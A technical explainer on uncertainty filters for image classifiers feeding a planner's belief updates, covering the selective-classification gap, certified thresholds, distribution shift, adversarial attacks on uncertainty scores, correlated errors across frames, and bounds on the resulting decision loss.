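Research on selective classification goes back to C. K. Chow's work on rejecting uncertain inputs in 1957. It usually describes a filter by a curve, which shows the accuracy of the accepted predictions at each level of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot compare this curve with that of an ideal filter, which accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all images is a, the ideal filter has 100% accuracy up to a coverage of a. Beyond that point all the right predictions are already in, so its accuracy at coverage c is a / c. The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy at the same coverage:

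Δ(c) = ideal accuracy at c − real accuracy at c

In the illustration with corrupted images, the model is right on 40% of images and the filter accepts 54%. An ideal filter at that coverage would reach 74% accuracy, while the real one reaches 44%. A better uncertainty score could close this gap of 30 percentage points. The other 26% of accepted predictions would still be wrong unless coverage were lowered, because the model doesn't have enough right predictions to fill the accepted set. On the clean images, the gap between the ideal and real filters is only 0.6 points.

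Rabanser and Papernot proved an upper limit on the gap, which is the sum of five error terms:

- Bayes noise is ambiguity in the image itself. If snow covers the lamp completely, no classifier can do better than guess from whatever else is in the picture.
- Approximation error arises when the network is too limited to compute the best answer that the image allows.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the filter accepts the wrong set of images, for example a confident misreading ahead of a hesitant correct reading.
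- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited number of images. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.
- A miscellaneous term covers practical faults, mainly imperfect training and a difference between the training images and the later ones.

The five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, so a designer can't read them as exact shares of it. They also affect one another, since a larger network often reduces both approximation error and ranking error.

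Rabanser and Papernot tested how image corruption affects the gap between the accuracy curve and the ideal one. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five severities, and pooled the 15 types at each severity. The gap widened as severity rose. They conclude that abstaining no longer picks out the easy images, and that the classifiers become over-confidently wrong. They also tested a cancer-detection model on images from a hospital system absent from its training data, and found that this kind of shift can contribute significantly to the gap too.

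The gap can widen even if the score separates correct from incorrect predictions as well as before. If the filter in the illustration kept its clean-image acceptance rates of 10% and 90% while the error rate rose to 60%, the gap would still grow from 0.6 to 9.5 points because there would be more errors to let through. The CIFAR-10-C result shows that filtering works less well on corrupted images, but we can't tell from the gap alone how much of this comes from lower accuracy and how much from a worse acceptance ratio. Pooling the corruptions also hides any differences between types such as fog and sensor noise.

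### What recalibration changes

Recalibrating a model to correct its overconfidence on corrupted images can change the filter's results, depending on whether the designer fixes the coverage or the uncertainty limit.

Suppose the filter always accepts the 80% of images with the highest confidence. Many recalibration methods apply one rising curve to all confidence values, turning 0.95 into 0.85 and 0.90 into 0.78, for example. This keeps the images in the same order, so the same ones make up the top 80%. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, the filter then accepts the same errors, and the gap doesn't change.

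With a fixed limit, as in the filter of Schäfers and colleagues, the same recalibration does change how many predictions pass. Suppose the limit on one minus the top probability is 0.1, and red and yellow have equal logits. Without recalibration, a green reading passes if green's logit leads those of red and yellow by at least 2.89. A temperature of 2 raises the required lead to 5.78, so fewer readings pass. A temperature of 0.961, which Schäfers and colleagues fitted for their traffic-light classifier, lowers it to 2.78, so slightly more pass.

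In this example, recalibrating has the same effect as moving the limit. If the error rate among accepted predictions falls after recalibration, a stricter limit on the old score would have given the same result, so the drop is not evidence that the score has improved.

Temperature scaling can also change the order slightly, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

| Image | Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
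|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

The filter would accept image A before image B at temperature 1, but B before A at temperature 3. In image A, two classes score moderately below the top class, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. In image B, one class already scores almost as high as the top class, so its probability can hardly rise further, and another scores far below.

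Temperature scaling barely narrowed the gap in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests, which suggests that such swaps are rare. A fitted temperature as close to 1 as 0.961 also leaves little room for swaps. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that swaps are rare because two images change places only at isolated temperatures, but this argument is weaker because moving from temperature 1 to 3 swaps every pair whose crossing point lies in between.

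Some recalibration methods make a filter worse. Histogram binning groups images into a few bins by confidence and gives every image in a bin the same confidence value, so the filter can only select at random within a bin.

A method has to reorder the images to narrow the gap. In the CIFAR-100 tests, an ensemble of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. This network added little information beyond the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but it added a lot on CIFAR-100. The features can therefore contain information about errors that softmax confidence leaves out. These tests used uncorrupted images, so they don't show that the features still contain this information under heavy noise.

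### Choosing a limit with a statistical guarantee

A limit of 0.1 on an uncertainty score does not mean that at most 10% of accepted predictions are wrong. To control that error rate, a designer can choose the limit using labelled images held back from training (calibration images).

The simplest way to choose an uncertainty threshold is to try many and keep the one with the highest coverage among those that meet the error target on the calibration images. This often fails because the chosen threshold may have met the target by luck. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this method with 200 calibration points and a target of 5%. The error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With a real detector of AI-generated images, the error rate exceeded the target in 34% to 52% of random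 data splits, depending on the target.

A certified threshold allows for this luck. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, demonstrates the method on a ResNet-18 network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 92.92% accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate limits before looking at any calibration labels. Gogulapati used 21 limits for each of five scores.
2. For each limit, count the calibration images that the filter accepts, m, and the errors among them, k.
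3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound U, which is the highest true error rate that would still give k or fewer errors in m images with a small probability δ′.
4. Among the limits whose bound is no higher than the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

The probability δ′ must be very small because the procedure makes many comparisons. Gogulapati wanted 95% confidence that all the bounds would hold at the same time. The study compared five scores, 21 limits and three sizes of calibration set, or 315 combinations, so δ′ was 0.05 / 315, about 0.00016.

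The chosen filter, with entropy as the score, accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of those predictions were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the bound was 4.03%, below the 5% target. On 10,000 test images, it accepted 84.82%, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

The test counts also fit the formula for the odds of error. The filter accepted 174 of the classifier's 708 wrong predictions (24.6%) and 8,308 of its 9,292 right ones (89.4%). Multiplying the original odds of error, 0.076, by the ratio of these acceptance rates, 0.275, gives 0.021, which corresponds to the observed error rate of 2.05% among accepted predictions. Even on clean images, this filter accepted about a quarter of the errors. Some of these errors were very confident, with eight among the 5,000 test predictions with the lowest entropy.

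A certificate also needs enough labelled images. A filter that made no errors on the calibration images would still have to accept 171 of them to certify a 5% target at Gogulapati's δ′. The certified entropy filter had 70.84% coverage with 250 calibration images and 84.82% with 1,000. The number of images needed also depends on the bound. Zhou and Wang calculate that certifying a 5% target takes 149 error-free predictions with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 1,520 with the looser Hoeffding bound, which is more than the 200 calibration points in their example.

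Gogulapati also tested whether internal features could improve the filter. One score, the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, was worse than entropy at separating right predictions from wrong ones (0.822 against 0.923, where 0.5 is chance). Combining the distance with entropy and top probability gave 0.881, still worse than entropy alone. With 250 calibration images, neither the distance nor this combination could certify the 5% target. The study covers one training run, one data set and a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence against feature-based scores in general.

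Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer a possible explanation. They found that most feature distances measure how well the classes separate, which softmax confidence already reflects. They removed the main directions of variation from the features and measured distances in what was left, comparing each image only with correctly classified training images of its predicted class. Adding this score to softmax confidence matched or improved the ordering in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were largest where softmax confidence was weakest, and some were very small.

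### When the certificate no longer applies

Gogulapati's certificate assumes that the calibration images and all later images are independent draws from the same population. A certificate obtained on clear photographs therefore does not cover snowy ones. Gogulapati did not test the method on corrupted images and warns that the name ShiftGuard is not evidence that it detects shifts.

Suppose the classifier got 60% of a set of corrupted images wrong and this filter's acceptance ratio stayed at 0.275. By the formula for the odds of error, about 29% of accepted predictions would be wrong, far above the 5% target. A higher acceptance ratio would raise that share further.

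Zhou and Wang measured what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated six groups of data that differed in how common errors were and how well the score separated errors from correct outputs. When calibration and test data came from all six groups, certified filters exceeded their target in at most 1% of trials. When the calibration data came from three groups and the test data from the other three, the same methods exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with the 10% allowed by the certificates.

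An uncertainty filter can exceed its target when the test data include a difficult group that was missing from calibration. In each run of one experiment, a detector of AI-generated images was calibrated on images from four generators and tested on images from three others, with a target of 20%. The filter never exceeded its target when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the target in 21% of runs that included two of them, and in every run that included all three. Some kinds of image corruption could have the same effect. A certificate calibrated on light rain and fog may hold on average but fail in heavy snow.

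As a cautious remedy, Zhou and Wang found a certified limit for each calibration group separately and used the strictest one. In the simulation with a 10% target, this cut the share of Clopper–Pearson trials that exceeded the target from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The remedy still gives no formal guarantee for a group absent from calibration.

Newer methods offer different guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a simple rule that picks the lowest confidence threshold whose measured risk meets the target. The rule's accuracy guarantee depends on how stable the chosen threshold is, which a designer can estimate by resampling the calibration data. But *Conformal Thinking* notes that distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in the calibration data, tends to break all guarantees of this kind.

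### Inputs chosen to produce confident errors

Unlike snow or sensor noise, a person who can choose or alter the input can deliberately exploit the filter's weak points. In an ordinary attack on a classifier, the attacker looks for a small change to an image that produces a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a change that also keeps the uncertainty score low. The acceptance ratio that a designer measured on ordinary faults is then a poor guide to the attacked images, because the attacker has selected them for being wrong and accepted.

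Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish two aims of such attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty score so that a later component or a human operator trusts unreliable predictions, which could send the car at the junction through a red light. An underconfidence attack raises the score so that the system discards good predictions and loses the use of its camera, which could leave the car waiting at a green light.

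Ledda and colleagues also describe an early defence that measured the variance between Monte Carlo dropout runs and rejected images whose variance exceeded a limit. It caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images while rejecting only 1% of normal ones. A later attack that took the variance into account got past the defence 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the images.

An attacker can damage an uncertainty filter without changing any of the network's predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes tiny changes to images that left a network's accuracy the same but made it more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Filtering then tends to concentrate errors among the accepted predictions, and a designer who monitored only accuracy would not notice. The attack worked on softmax confidence,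 ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a network trained specifically to abstain. One version needed no knowledge of the network under attack.

Attacks can also make a model confident about images from outside its training categories. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested CIFAR-10-trained models on photographs of house numbers. In one example, a model designed to estimate uncertainty was only about 50% confident before the attack, so a filter could have rejected the image. After the attack, the model was extremely confident in a wrong answer.

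A system's owner may also manipulate its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can alter uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while the model keeps its high accuracy. For example, an institution could make its model appear uncertain about people it prefers not to serve. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the institution ran the model it claims to have run.

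Adversarial training, a common defence against outside attackers, adds attacked images to the training process. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines it as a defence for uncertainty scores as well as for answers. The two don't always improve together. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several forms of adversarial training on clean, attacked and corrupted CIFAR photographs. One newer method had higher average accuracy over clean and attacked images than standard adversarial training (69.9% versus 68.1%). Its score for errors that pass the filter was slightly worse (8.00 versus 7.85), although higher accuracy should have improved it.

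Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of attacked images a filter could accept while keeping errors to 5% of the accepted predictions. For three strong existing methods, the share was only 26%, 23% and 18%. They then designed a training method that penalises changes in the model's uncertainty as well as in its answers, which substantially increased the share accepted at the same error rate and also gave better results on ordinary corruptions. The tests used only small photographs, and they leave larger data sets, object detection and video to future work.

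## How an accepted error changes the belief

When a prediction passes the filter, the system combines it with its existing belief by multiplying the two. A strong existing belief can therefore outweigh a misreading made with low confidence, but a confident misreading can overturn that belief in a single step.

### The belief update

The system first works out what to expect before it uses the new image. From the old belief b and the last action a, it computes the probability of each next state:

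Pr(s′ | b, a) = Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the car was certain a moment ago that the light was red. In the junction benchmark of Schäfers and colleagues, a red light stays red with probability 0.8 at each step, so the predicted belief is 80% red. (The paper also gives red a 0.3 probability of turning yellow, so the two figures can't both be right.)

In the standard update, the system then multiplies each state's predicted probability by O(z | s′), the probability of the new observation in that state. It divides the results by their total so that they sum to one. For camera images nobody can write down O, so Schäfers and colleagues rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

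O(image | colour) = Pr(colour | image) × Pr(image) / Pr(colour)

The perception model f supplies an estimate of the first term on the right. Pr(image) is the same for every colour, so it cancels when the system divides by the total. Pr(colour) is the prior, the probability of each colour before anyone looks at the image. Schäfers and colleagues make it uniform, so it cancels too. This leaves

new belief in s′ ∝ f(colour in s′ | image) × O(siren reading | s′) × Pr(s′ | b, a)

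where ∝ means that the system still has to divide by the total. If only red and green are possible and the siren reading favours neither, the rule becomes a statement about odds:

new odds of green = predicted odds of green × f(green | image) / f(red | image)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is 1 for an output of 50% green and 49 for an output of 98% green.

Schäfers and colleagues also reach this rule in another way. They treat the prediction and the classifier's output as two opinions about the state and multiply them, which is an established way of pooling opinions.

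The uniform prior matters because a classifier also learns how common each class is in its training images. Suppose 60% of the training images showed green lights and 40% showed red. If an image is too noisy to provide any evidence, the classifier's best output is a 60% probability of green, which the update would treat as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of green. Dividing each class's probability by its training frequency before the update would bring the ratio back to 1.

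### What the theorem guarantees

Schäfers and colleagues prove that their update gives the same belief as the standard one if the perception model is perfect, meaning that f(colour | image) equals the true probability Pr(colour | image). The proof substitutes the rewritten O into the standard update and cancels the common terms. It uses the uniform prior and assumes that the image depends only on the visual part of the state.

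Calibration alone does not meet this condition, because it only concerns average accuracy at each confidence level. A calibrated classifier may assign 98% confidence to its label for a snowy image when that label has only a 50% chance of being correct. The correct likelihood ratio for that image is 1, but the update uses 49.

### The two filters

Schäfers and colleagues define two ways of adjusting the output before the update. One, the threshold filter, replaces the output with a uniform distribution if the uncertainty score u exceeds ε. The likelihood ratio between any two colours is then 1, so the image leaves their odds unchanged.

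The other is the weighted filter, which mixes the output with the uniform distribution in proportion to the uncertainty. With n visual states, it uses

- u × 1/n + (1 − u) × f(s | image) if u < 0.5
- 1/n otherwise

With the weighted filter, the designer doesn't have to choose ε. Schäfers and colleagues describe the filter as a smooth interpolation, but the output's weight still drops abruptly from about one half to zero at u = 0.5.

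### One image at a red light

In this example, a light is either red or green, and the uncertainty score is one minus the top probability. The light is actually red and the predicted belief is 80% red, so the predicted odds of green are 0.25.

| Output for the image | Treatment | Likelihood ratio for green | Belief in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% green | Used as it is | 49 | 92.5% |
| 98% green | Weighted, u = 0.02 | 32.8 | 89.1% |
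| 60% green | Used as it is | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| 60% green | Weighted, u = 0.4 | 1.27 | 24.1% |
| Any | Rejected | 1 | 20.0% |

All the outputs in the table that favour green are wrong. Even without a filter, the hesitant one would lower the probability of red by only 7 percentage points, because the earlier evidence for red outweighs it. The confident one lowers it by 72 points, from 80% to less than 8%. A threshold filter with a limit of 0.1 removes the hesitant error but accepts the confident one.

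The weighted filter barely helps with the confident error. It replaces 98% with 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 98%, or about 97%. With this score and two colours, it divides any very high likelihood ratio by about 1.5. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers the belief in green only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

These figures depend on the uncertainty score. The entropy of a 98% output over two colours is 0.14 bits, so a threshold filter with a limit of 0.1 bits would reject it, and the weighted filter would leave the belief at 72% green. With Monte Carlo dropout, the spread can be close to zero if all the runs agree on 98%. Neither filter would then change the output, and the belief would be 92.5% green.

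Schäfers and colleagues point out that both filters return the original output when u is zero, so their theorem still holds with the filters in place. This property prevents the filters from distorting a perfect model's correct probabilities, but it also means that an imperfect model's confident errors enter the update unchanged.

### How long the error lasts

Later images can undo the mistake. Suppose the light stays red, the system treats its color as fixed, and every later image yields a 60% probability of red. Each image then divides the odds of green by 1.5. Seven images bring the belief in green below one half, and ten are enough to cancel the factor of 49.

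This assumes that the system uses those images. A threshold filter with a limit of 0.1 would reject all of them, because their uncertainty is 0.4. Since it would already have accepted the confident error, the belief would stay at 92.5% green until a confident correct image arrived. The weighted filter accepts the corrections but shrinks the effect of each one by a much larger proportion than it shrank the error's, so it would need fifteen images to cancel the error.

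An output of exactly zero is worse. Softmax never outputs zero in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds a small enough number down to zero. If the output for red is zero, the updated belief in red is also zero, and no later image can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

If the light can change, the prediction step also weakens old errors. Suppose a green light stays green with probability 0.6, as in the benchmark, a red one stays red with probability 0.8, and there is no yellow. Without new evidence, a belief of 92.5% green falls to 57% after one step, 43% after two and 37% after three, and it settles at one third. The effect of correct readings fades at the same rate. If the belief was 100% red when the car's camera failed, it would also drift towards one third green.

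When the world changes quickly, a single confident error affects the belief only briefly, though the car may act on it before the effect fades. Errors that recur with every new image are harder to recover from.

### Repeated images with the same fault

In a POMDP, the probability of an observation depends only on the current state, so when the light is red, misreading one image doesn't make misreading the next more likely. Sensor noise that changes at random from frame to frame may come close to meeting this assumption, but dirt stays on the lens and can cause the same mistake in every image.

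Suppose the belief again starts at 80% red, and dirt makes the perception model give green a probability of 70% in three images in a row. Each image multiplies the odds of green by 7/3, so the three images multiply the odds by 12.7 and raise the belief in green from 20% to 76%. If the dirt fully determines the output, the second and third images add no information, so the system should count the output at most once. Counting it once would raise the belief in green to only 37%, even if the 70% were justified.

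The number of images per second then affects the belief as much as their quality does. *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (2016) gives a realistic rate, describing a small drone that classifies objects and combines the results about 13 times a second. If the light can't change, a fault that makes each image favour green by only 55% to 45% would, at that rate, raise the belief in green from 20% to 77% in one second and to 98% in two.

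A threshold on one minus the top probability would reject the images in both examples. Monte Carlo dropout might accept them, because its runs can agree closely on 70% or 55%. Even the first threshold, set at 0.1, accepts an output of 91% green, and two such images raise the belief in green to 96%.

Engineers have good reason to combine frames despite this risk. *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets* (2015), a study with the iCub humanoid robot, calculates that combining 3 images would give 78% accuracy and combining 21 would give 97%. These figures match a majority vote among independent images that are each right 70% of the time. The study adds that this assumption of independence never holds, because consecutive images in a stream are always correlated. If one fault causes all the errors, combining 21 images is no more accurate than using one.

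Tracking the model's uncertainty over time addresses part of the problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Aware Semantic Localization and Mapping* (Tchuiev and Indelman, 2021) describes a robot that runs several variants of a classifier, for example by using dropout, and carries each variant's results through the whole sequence of images, so it ends with a set of beliefs instead of one. Suppose one variant gives green a probability of 70% on each of three images and another gives it 40%. If both start from a 20% belief in green, the first ends at 76% and the second at 7%, so the accumulated beliefs disagree much more than the individual outputs did. Averaging the two outputs to 55% at each step would have given a single belief of 31% and hidden this disagreement.

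The method still assumes that time steps are independent. If every variant misreads the dirty image in the same way, the whole cloud moves towards the wrong colour and stays narrow.

### When more images are guaranteed to help

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated images eventually give a household robot a workable plan. The robot asks a vision-language model about individual facts, such as whether a cabinet is open, and reads off the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most likely, the robot treats the fact as not visible and leaves its belief unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the log-odds of the model's answer to the log-odds of its belief. For a single true-or-false fact, this is the same as multiplying the odds by the likelihood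 ratio.

The robot then collects the most likely states until their combined probability reaches a limit θ, and looks for a plan that works from all of them. The result states that after a finite number of steps, such a plan will also work from the true state. It requires three things:

- The true state stays fixed while the observations accumulate.
- There is a margin γ above zero such that, in every observation where a fact is visible, the model gives the correct answer a probability at least γ higher than the incorrect one.
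- Even the least visible fact is visible in a share ρ of the steps, with ρ above zero.

Under the margin condition, the correct answer always has a probability of at least 0.5 + γ/2. Each visible observation therefore adds at least a fixed amount C to the log-odds of the truth:

C = ln[(0.5 + γ/2) / (0.5 − γ/2)]

After T steps, starting from even odds, the log-odds of the truth are at least ρTC for every fact. The probability that the belief gives to the wrong answer is then at most e^(−ρTC) per fact. Azran and colleagues also prove that the true state must be in the robot's set if these errors add up to less than θ. With |F| facts, this happens once

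T > (ln |F| − ln θ) / (ρC)

With ten facts, a limit of 0.9, answers that are always at least 60% correct (γ = 0.2) and facts that are visible half the time (ρ = 0.5), the formula gives 12 steps. The proof requires at least ρT visible observations in T steps, so ρ must be a guaranteed share of the steps, not just a long-run average.

Persistent errors do not meet these conditions. A dirty lens that makes the model favour green at a red light violates the margin condition from the first image. The observations do not have to be independent, because if every observation favours the truth, correlations between them can't move the belief away from it.

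By the same proof, if every image favours the wrong colour by at least γ, the log-odds of that colour grow by at least C with each image, and the belief approaches certainty in it as quickly as it would in the correct colour. More images therefore increase the system's certainty without correcting the error.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the average evidence per image. Suppose the model assigns 60% probability to the correct colour on most images, but 98% to the wrong colour on the rest. One such error cancels the evidence from almost ten correct images. If more than about 9% of images are confident errors, the belief about an unchanging light will drift to the wrong colour in the long run, even if the model reads nine in ten images correctly. A designer therefore can't judge from accuracy alone whether repeated images will help.

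Azran and colleagues note that designers can test the margin and the visibility rate for a given model and task. The test would need to include images with persistent faults, because a margin measured on clear images can disappear when the lens is dirty. In one of their examples, the view is misleading because a radio stands behind the robot's gripper, and the vision-language model wrongly answers that the robot is holding a book. Another image is likely to produce the same answer as long as the robot and the radio stay where they are.

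### Models that allow for shared errors

To handle persistent faults, a system needs a rule that gives agreement between readings less weight when they are likely to share errors. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) develops such a rule for several classifiers that judge the same object. Multiplying the classifiers' outputs is optimal if the outputs are independent given the true class and the prior is uniform. If two classifiers each assign 60%, 20% and 20% to three classes, multiplying and normalizing their outputs raises the first class to 82%.

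Their alternative learns from labelled examples how each classifier's outputs vary for each true class, and how much of this variation the classifiers share. The more variation they share, the less their agreement reduces the uncertainty. At a correlation of 1, combining them doesn't reduce it at all, so in this example the first class stays at 60%. In simulations with highly correlated classifiers, the methods that assumed independence did worse than a single classifier. Trick and Rothkopf also tested pairs of bookmakers, whose predictions for football matches had correlations between 0.955 and 0.996. Adding the second bookmaker barely increased their model's certainty, which is correct for such high correlations.

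The same reasoning applies when one classifier processes successive images, but we need suitable data to estimate the correlation between its errors. Clear images with few errors are of little use for estimating how errors repeat when the lens is dirty.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, dealt with successive images directly. Their robot looks for doors and signs inside buildings. They point out that its readings are independent only given both the object and everything else in the scene that affects the picture. Since modelling the whole scene is impractical, they approximate its influence by the distance between viewpoints. In their simpler model, the new belief is a mixture:

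new belief = α × (belief after a normal update) + (1 − α) × (old belief)

The weight α is zero if the robot has not moved since an earlier reading, so a second image from the same spot does not change the belief. α rises in proportion to the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint and reaches 1 at three metres. In the traffic-light example with three outputs of 70% green, a stationary car's belief in green would stay at 37% after the first image. If the car moved one metre between images, its belief would reach 51% after all three, compared with 76% under the normal update. A more flexible version learns from data how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

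Velez and colleagues report much better detection than alternative methods, in simulation and on a real robot. Distance works well for faults that depend on the viewing angle, such as glare or a pillar in the way, but poorly for lens dirt, which moves with the camera, and for snow on the lamp, which stays there however far the car moves.

A designer can instead add the fault to the hidden state. Suppose the lens has a 5% chance of being so dirty that the model always reads green, and that it stays clean or dirty throughout. With a clean lens, the model reads either colour correctly 98% of the time. If the belief starts at 80% red and the light does not change, one green reading moves it to 78% green. A second raises it to 83%, and a third leaves it there, because a dirty lens would also produce repeated green readings. If the hidden state left out the fault, the belief would be 99.8% green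 after two readings. But the designer has to anticipate the fault and estimate how common it is.

Other methods learn how reliable each source is without modelling shared errors. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) combined the judgements of volunteers who searched telescope images for supernovae. For each volunteer, the method estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. Another version lets the matrix change as the volunteer improves or gets worse.

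Applied to the junction, such a table would replace the model's stated confidence with its past error rates. If the model answered "green" for 95% of green lights and 60% of red ones in snow, a green reading would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, even at 98% stated confidence. It would raise the belief that the light is green from 20% to 28%. But the method assumes that errors are independent given the true class, so each repeated green reading of the same snowy lamp would still raise the belief further. Simpson and colleagues note that the independent version performed as well as more demanding methods that model dependence. That is plausible for volunteers with different backgrounds, but much less so for one camera that repeatedly takes the same picture.

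### Several facts from one image

A fault can also cause several errors in the same image. Glare might make a model misjudge both the colour of the light and whether the crossing is empty. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) tests what happens when a system ignores that errors can share a cause. The method multiplies the probabilities of individual facts as if they were independent, removes impossible combinations, and keeps the smallest set of states whose combined probability reaches a target.

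The test used calibrated probabilities from the vision-language model GPT-4.1 in three planning domains and simulated a fault that reverses a whole group of them at once. For instance, a probability of 90% would become 10%. The fault occurred in up to half the cases. The method received the correct overall probability of each fact but no information about how the facts were connected.

With a target of 90%, the sets contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases. The single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8% of cases. Ignoring the correlation mainly made the sets larger, up to 4.6 times the necessary size. On average, the method overstated the probability of its sets by at most 4.4 percentage points, but in the worst setting only 27% of the sets actually reached the target.

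This result is reassuring about correlation but does not cover confident errors, because the method received correct probabilities for every fact. When Azran and Keren used the actual outputs of six vision-language models, with calibration but without the simulated fault, the share of sets that contained the true state ranged from 44% to 95%, against the same 90% target. A set of likely states protects a planner only if the perception model assigns the true state enough probability for the set to include it.

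### When the output and the prediction share no possible state

The system can't update its belief by multiplication if the perception model gives zero probability to every state the system considers possible. In the junction benchmark, a yellow light always turns green at the next step, so a car that was certain of yellow will predict green with certainty. If the perception model then gives green zero probability, the product is zero for every state, and the system can't divide by the total because it is also zero.

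Schäfers and colleagues handle this case by resetting the belief to a uniform distribution over all states. The benchmark has three colours, seven positions and two siren states, so each of the 42 combinations gets the same probability. The reset erases the car's information about the siren as well as the light, even if only the camera was at fault. It also erases the car's position information, but the car observes its position exactly at the next step.

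The reset happens only if the model gives green a probability of exactly zero. If it gives green one in a million, the product is still positive for green and zero for the other colours. After normalisation, the belief is 100% green, the same as if the image had matched the prediction. A tiny change in the model's output can therefore switch the belief from 100% green to one that favours no colour.

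Near-zero outputs can also distort the belief when several states remain possible. Suppose a robot on a grid can only be in cell A or cell B, but the perception model assigns almost all the probability to a distant cell C, with one in a million for A and one in a billion for B. The update correctly rules out C but multiplies the odds of A over B by 1,000. The belief then places nearly all its probability on A because of the ratio of two tiny probabilities in an incorrect output. The threshold filter would not prevent this, because the model's confidence in C was almost 100%.

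## How a wrong belief becomes a wrong action

A planner compares the expected loss of each action under its current belief and picks the action with the lowest. Even a badly wrong belief does no harm if it leaves that choice unchanged. If it changes the choice, the harm depends on the losses from the actions and whether the system can reverse them.

### The choice at the red light

Suppose the penalty is 100 for running a red light, a total of 15 for waiting, and zero for crossing on green. If the belief gives red a probability of r, the expected penalty for crossing is 100r, so the planner crosses when r is below 15%. The table applies this rule to the beliefs calculated in the previous section, where the light is red and the belief before the new image gave red a probability of 80%.

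| Output for the image | Treatment | Belief in red | Expected cost of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% green | Used as it is | 7.5% | 7.5 | Cross |
| 98% green | Weighted, u = 0.02 | 10.9% | 10.9 | Cross |
| 60% green | Used as it is | 72.7% | 72.7 | Wait |
| 60% green | Weighted, u = 0.4 | 75.9% | 75.9 | Wait |
| Any | Rejected | 80.0% | 80.0 | Wait |

Under the belief the car would hold without the bad image, crossing has an expected loss of 80 and waiting has a loss of 15, so the confident error adds 65 to the expected loss. The light is in fact red, so the car's loss will be 100 instead of 15.

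The weighted filter moves the belief slightly towards the truth, but the car still crosses and the loss is still 65. If the filter used entropy as its uncertainty score, the belief in red would be 28% and the car would wait. A small improvement in the belief reduces the loss here only if it raises the belief in red above 15%.

### A bound on the loss

The loss from one wrong choice can't exceed the range of possible returns multiplied by the distance between the correct belief and the one the system acted on. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, proved a bound of this kind for planners that save time by planning for only a sample of beliefs. The same proof steps apply when the system acts on a belief produced by a misread image.

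Write each plan as a list α of its returns, one for each state. At the junction, waiting returns −15 whatever the colour, while crossing returns −100 on red and 0 on green. The expected return of a plan under a belief b is the sum of b(s) × α(s) over all states, written b · α. Now let b be the belief without the bad image and b̃ the belief with it, and let α and α̃ be the best plans for each. The loss is

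b · α − b · α̃

Since α̃ is the best plan under b̃, the quantity b̃ · α̃ − b̃ · α is never negative. Adding it to the loss can't make the total smaller, so

loss ≤ (b − b̃) · (α − α̃)

The right-hand side is at most the largest difference between the two plans' returns in any state, multiplied by the sum of |b(s) − b̃(s)| over all states. This sum is the L1 distance between the beliefs. No difference in returns can exceed the range R between the best and worst possible return, which gives

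loss ≤ R × L1 distance

At the junction, the confident error lowers the probability of red by 0.725 and raises that of green by the same amount, so the L1 distance is 1.45. Returns range from −100 to 0, so the bound on the loss is 145, while the actual loss is 65.

Each step of the derivation loosens the bound. The first adds the 7.5 that crossing appears to save under the wrong belief, which raises 65 to 72.5. The second treats the two plans as if they differed by 85 in both states, which gives 123, although waiting is 85 better on red and 15 worse on green. Replacing 85 with the full range of 100 gives 145. The bound is even looser over many time steps, because Pineau and colleagues divide the range of one-step rewards by 1 − γ to cover all future rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this multiplies the range by 20.

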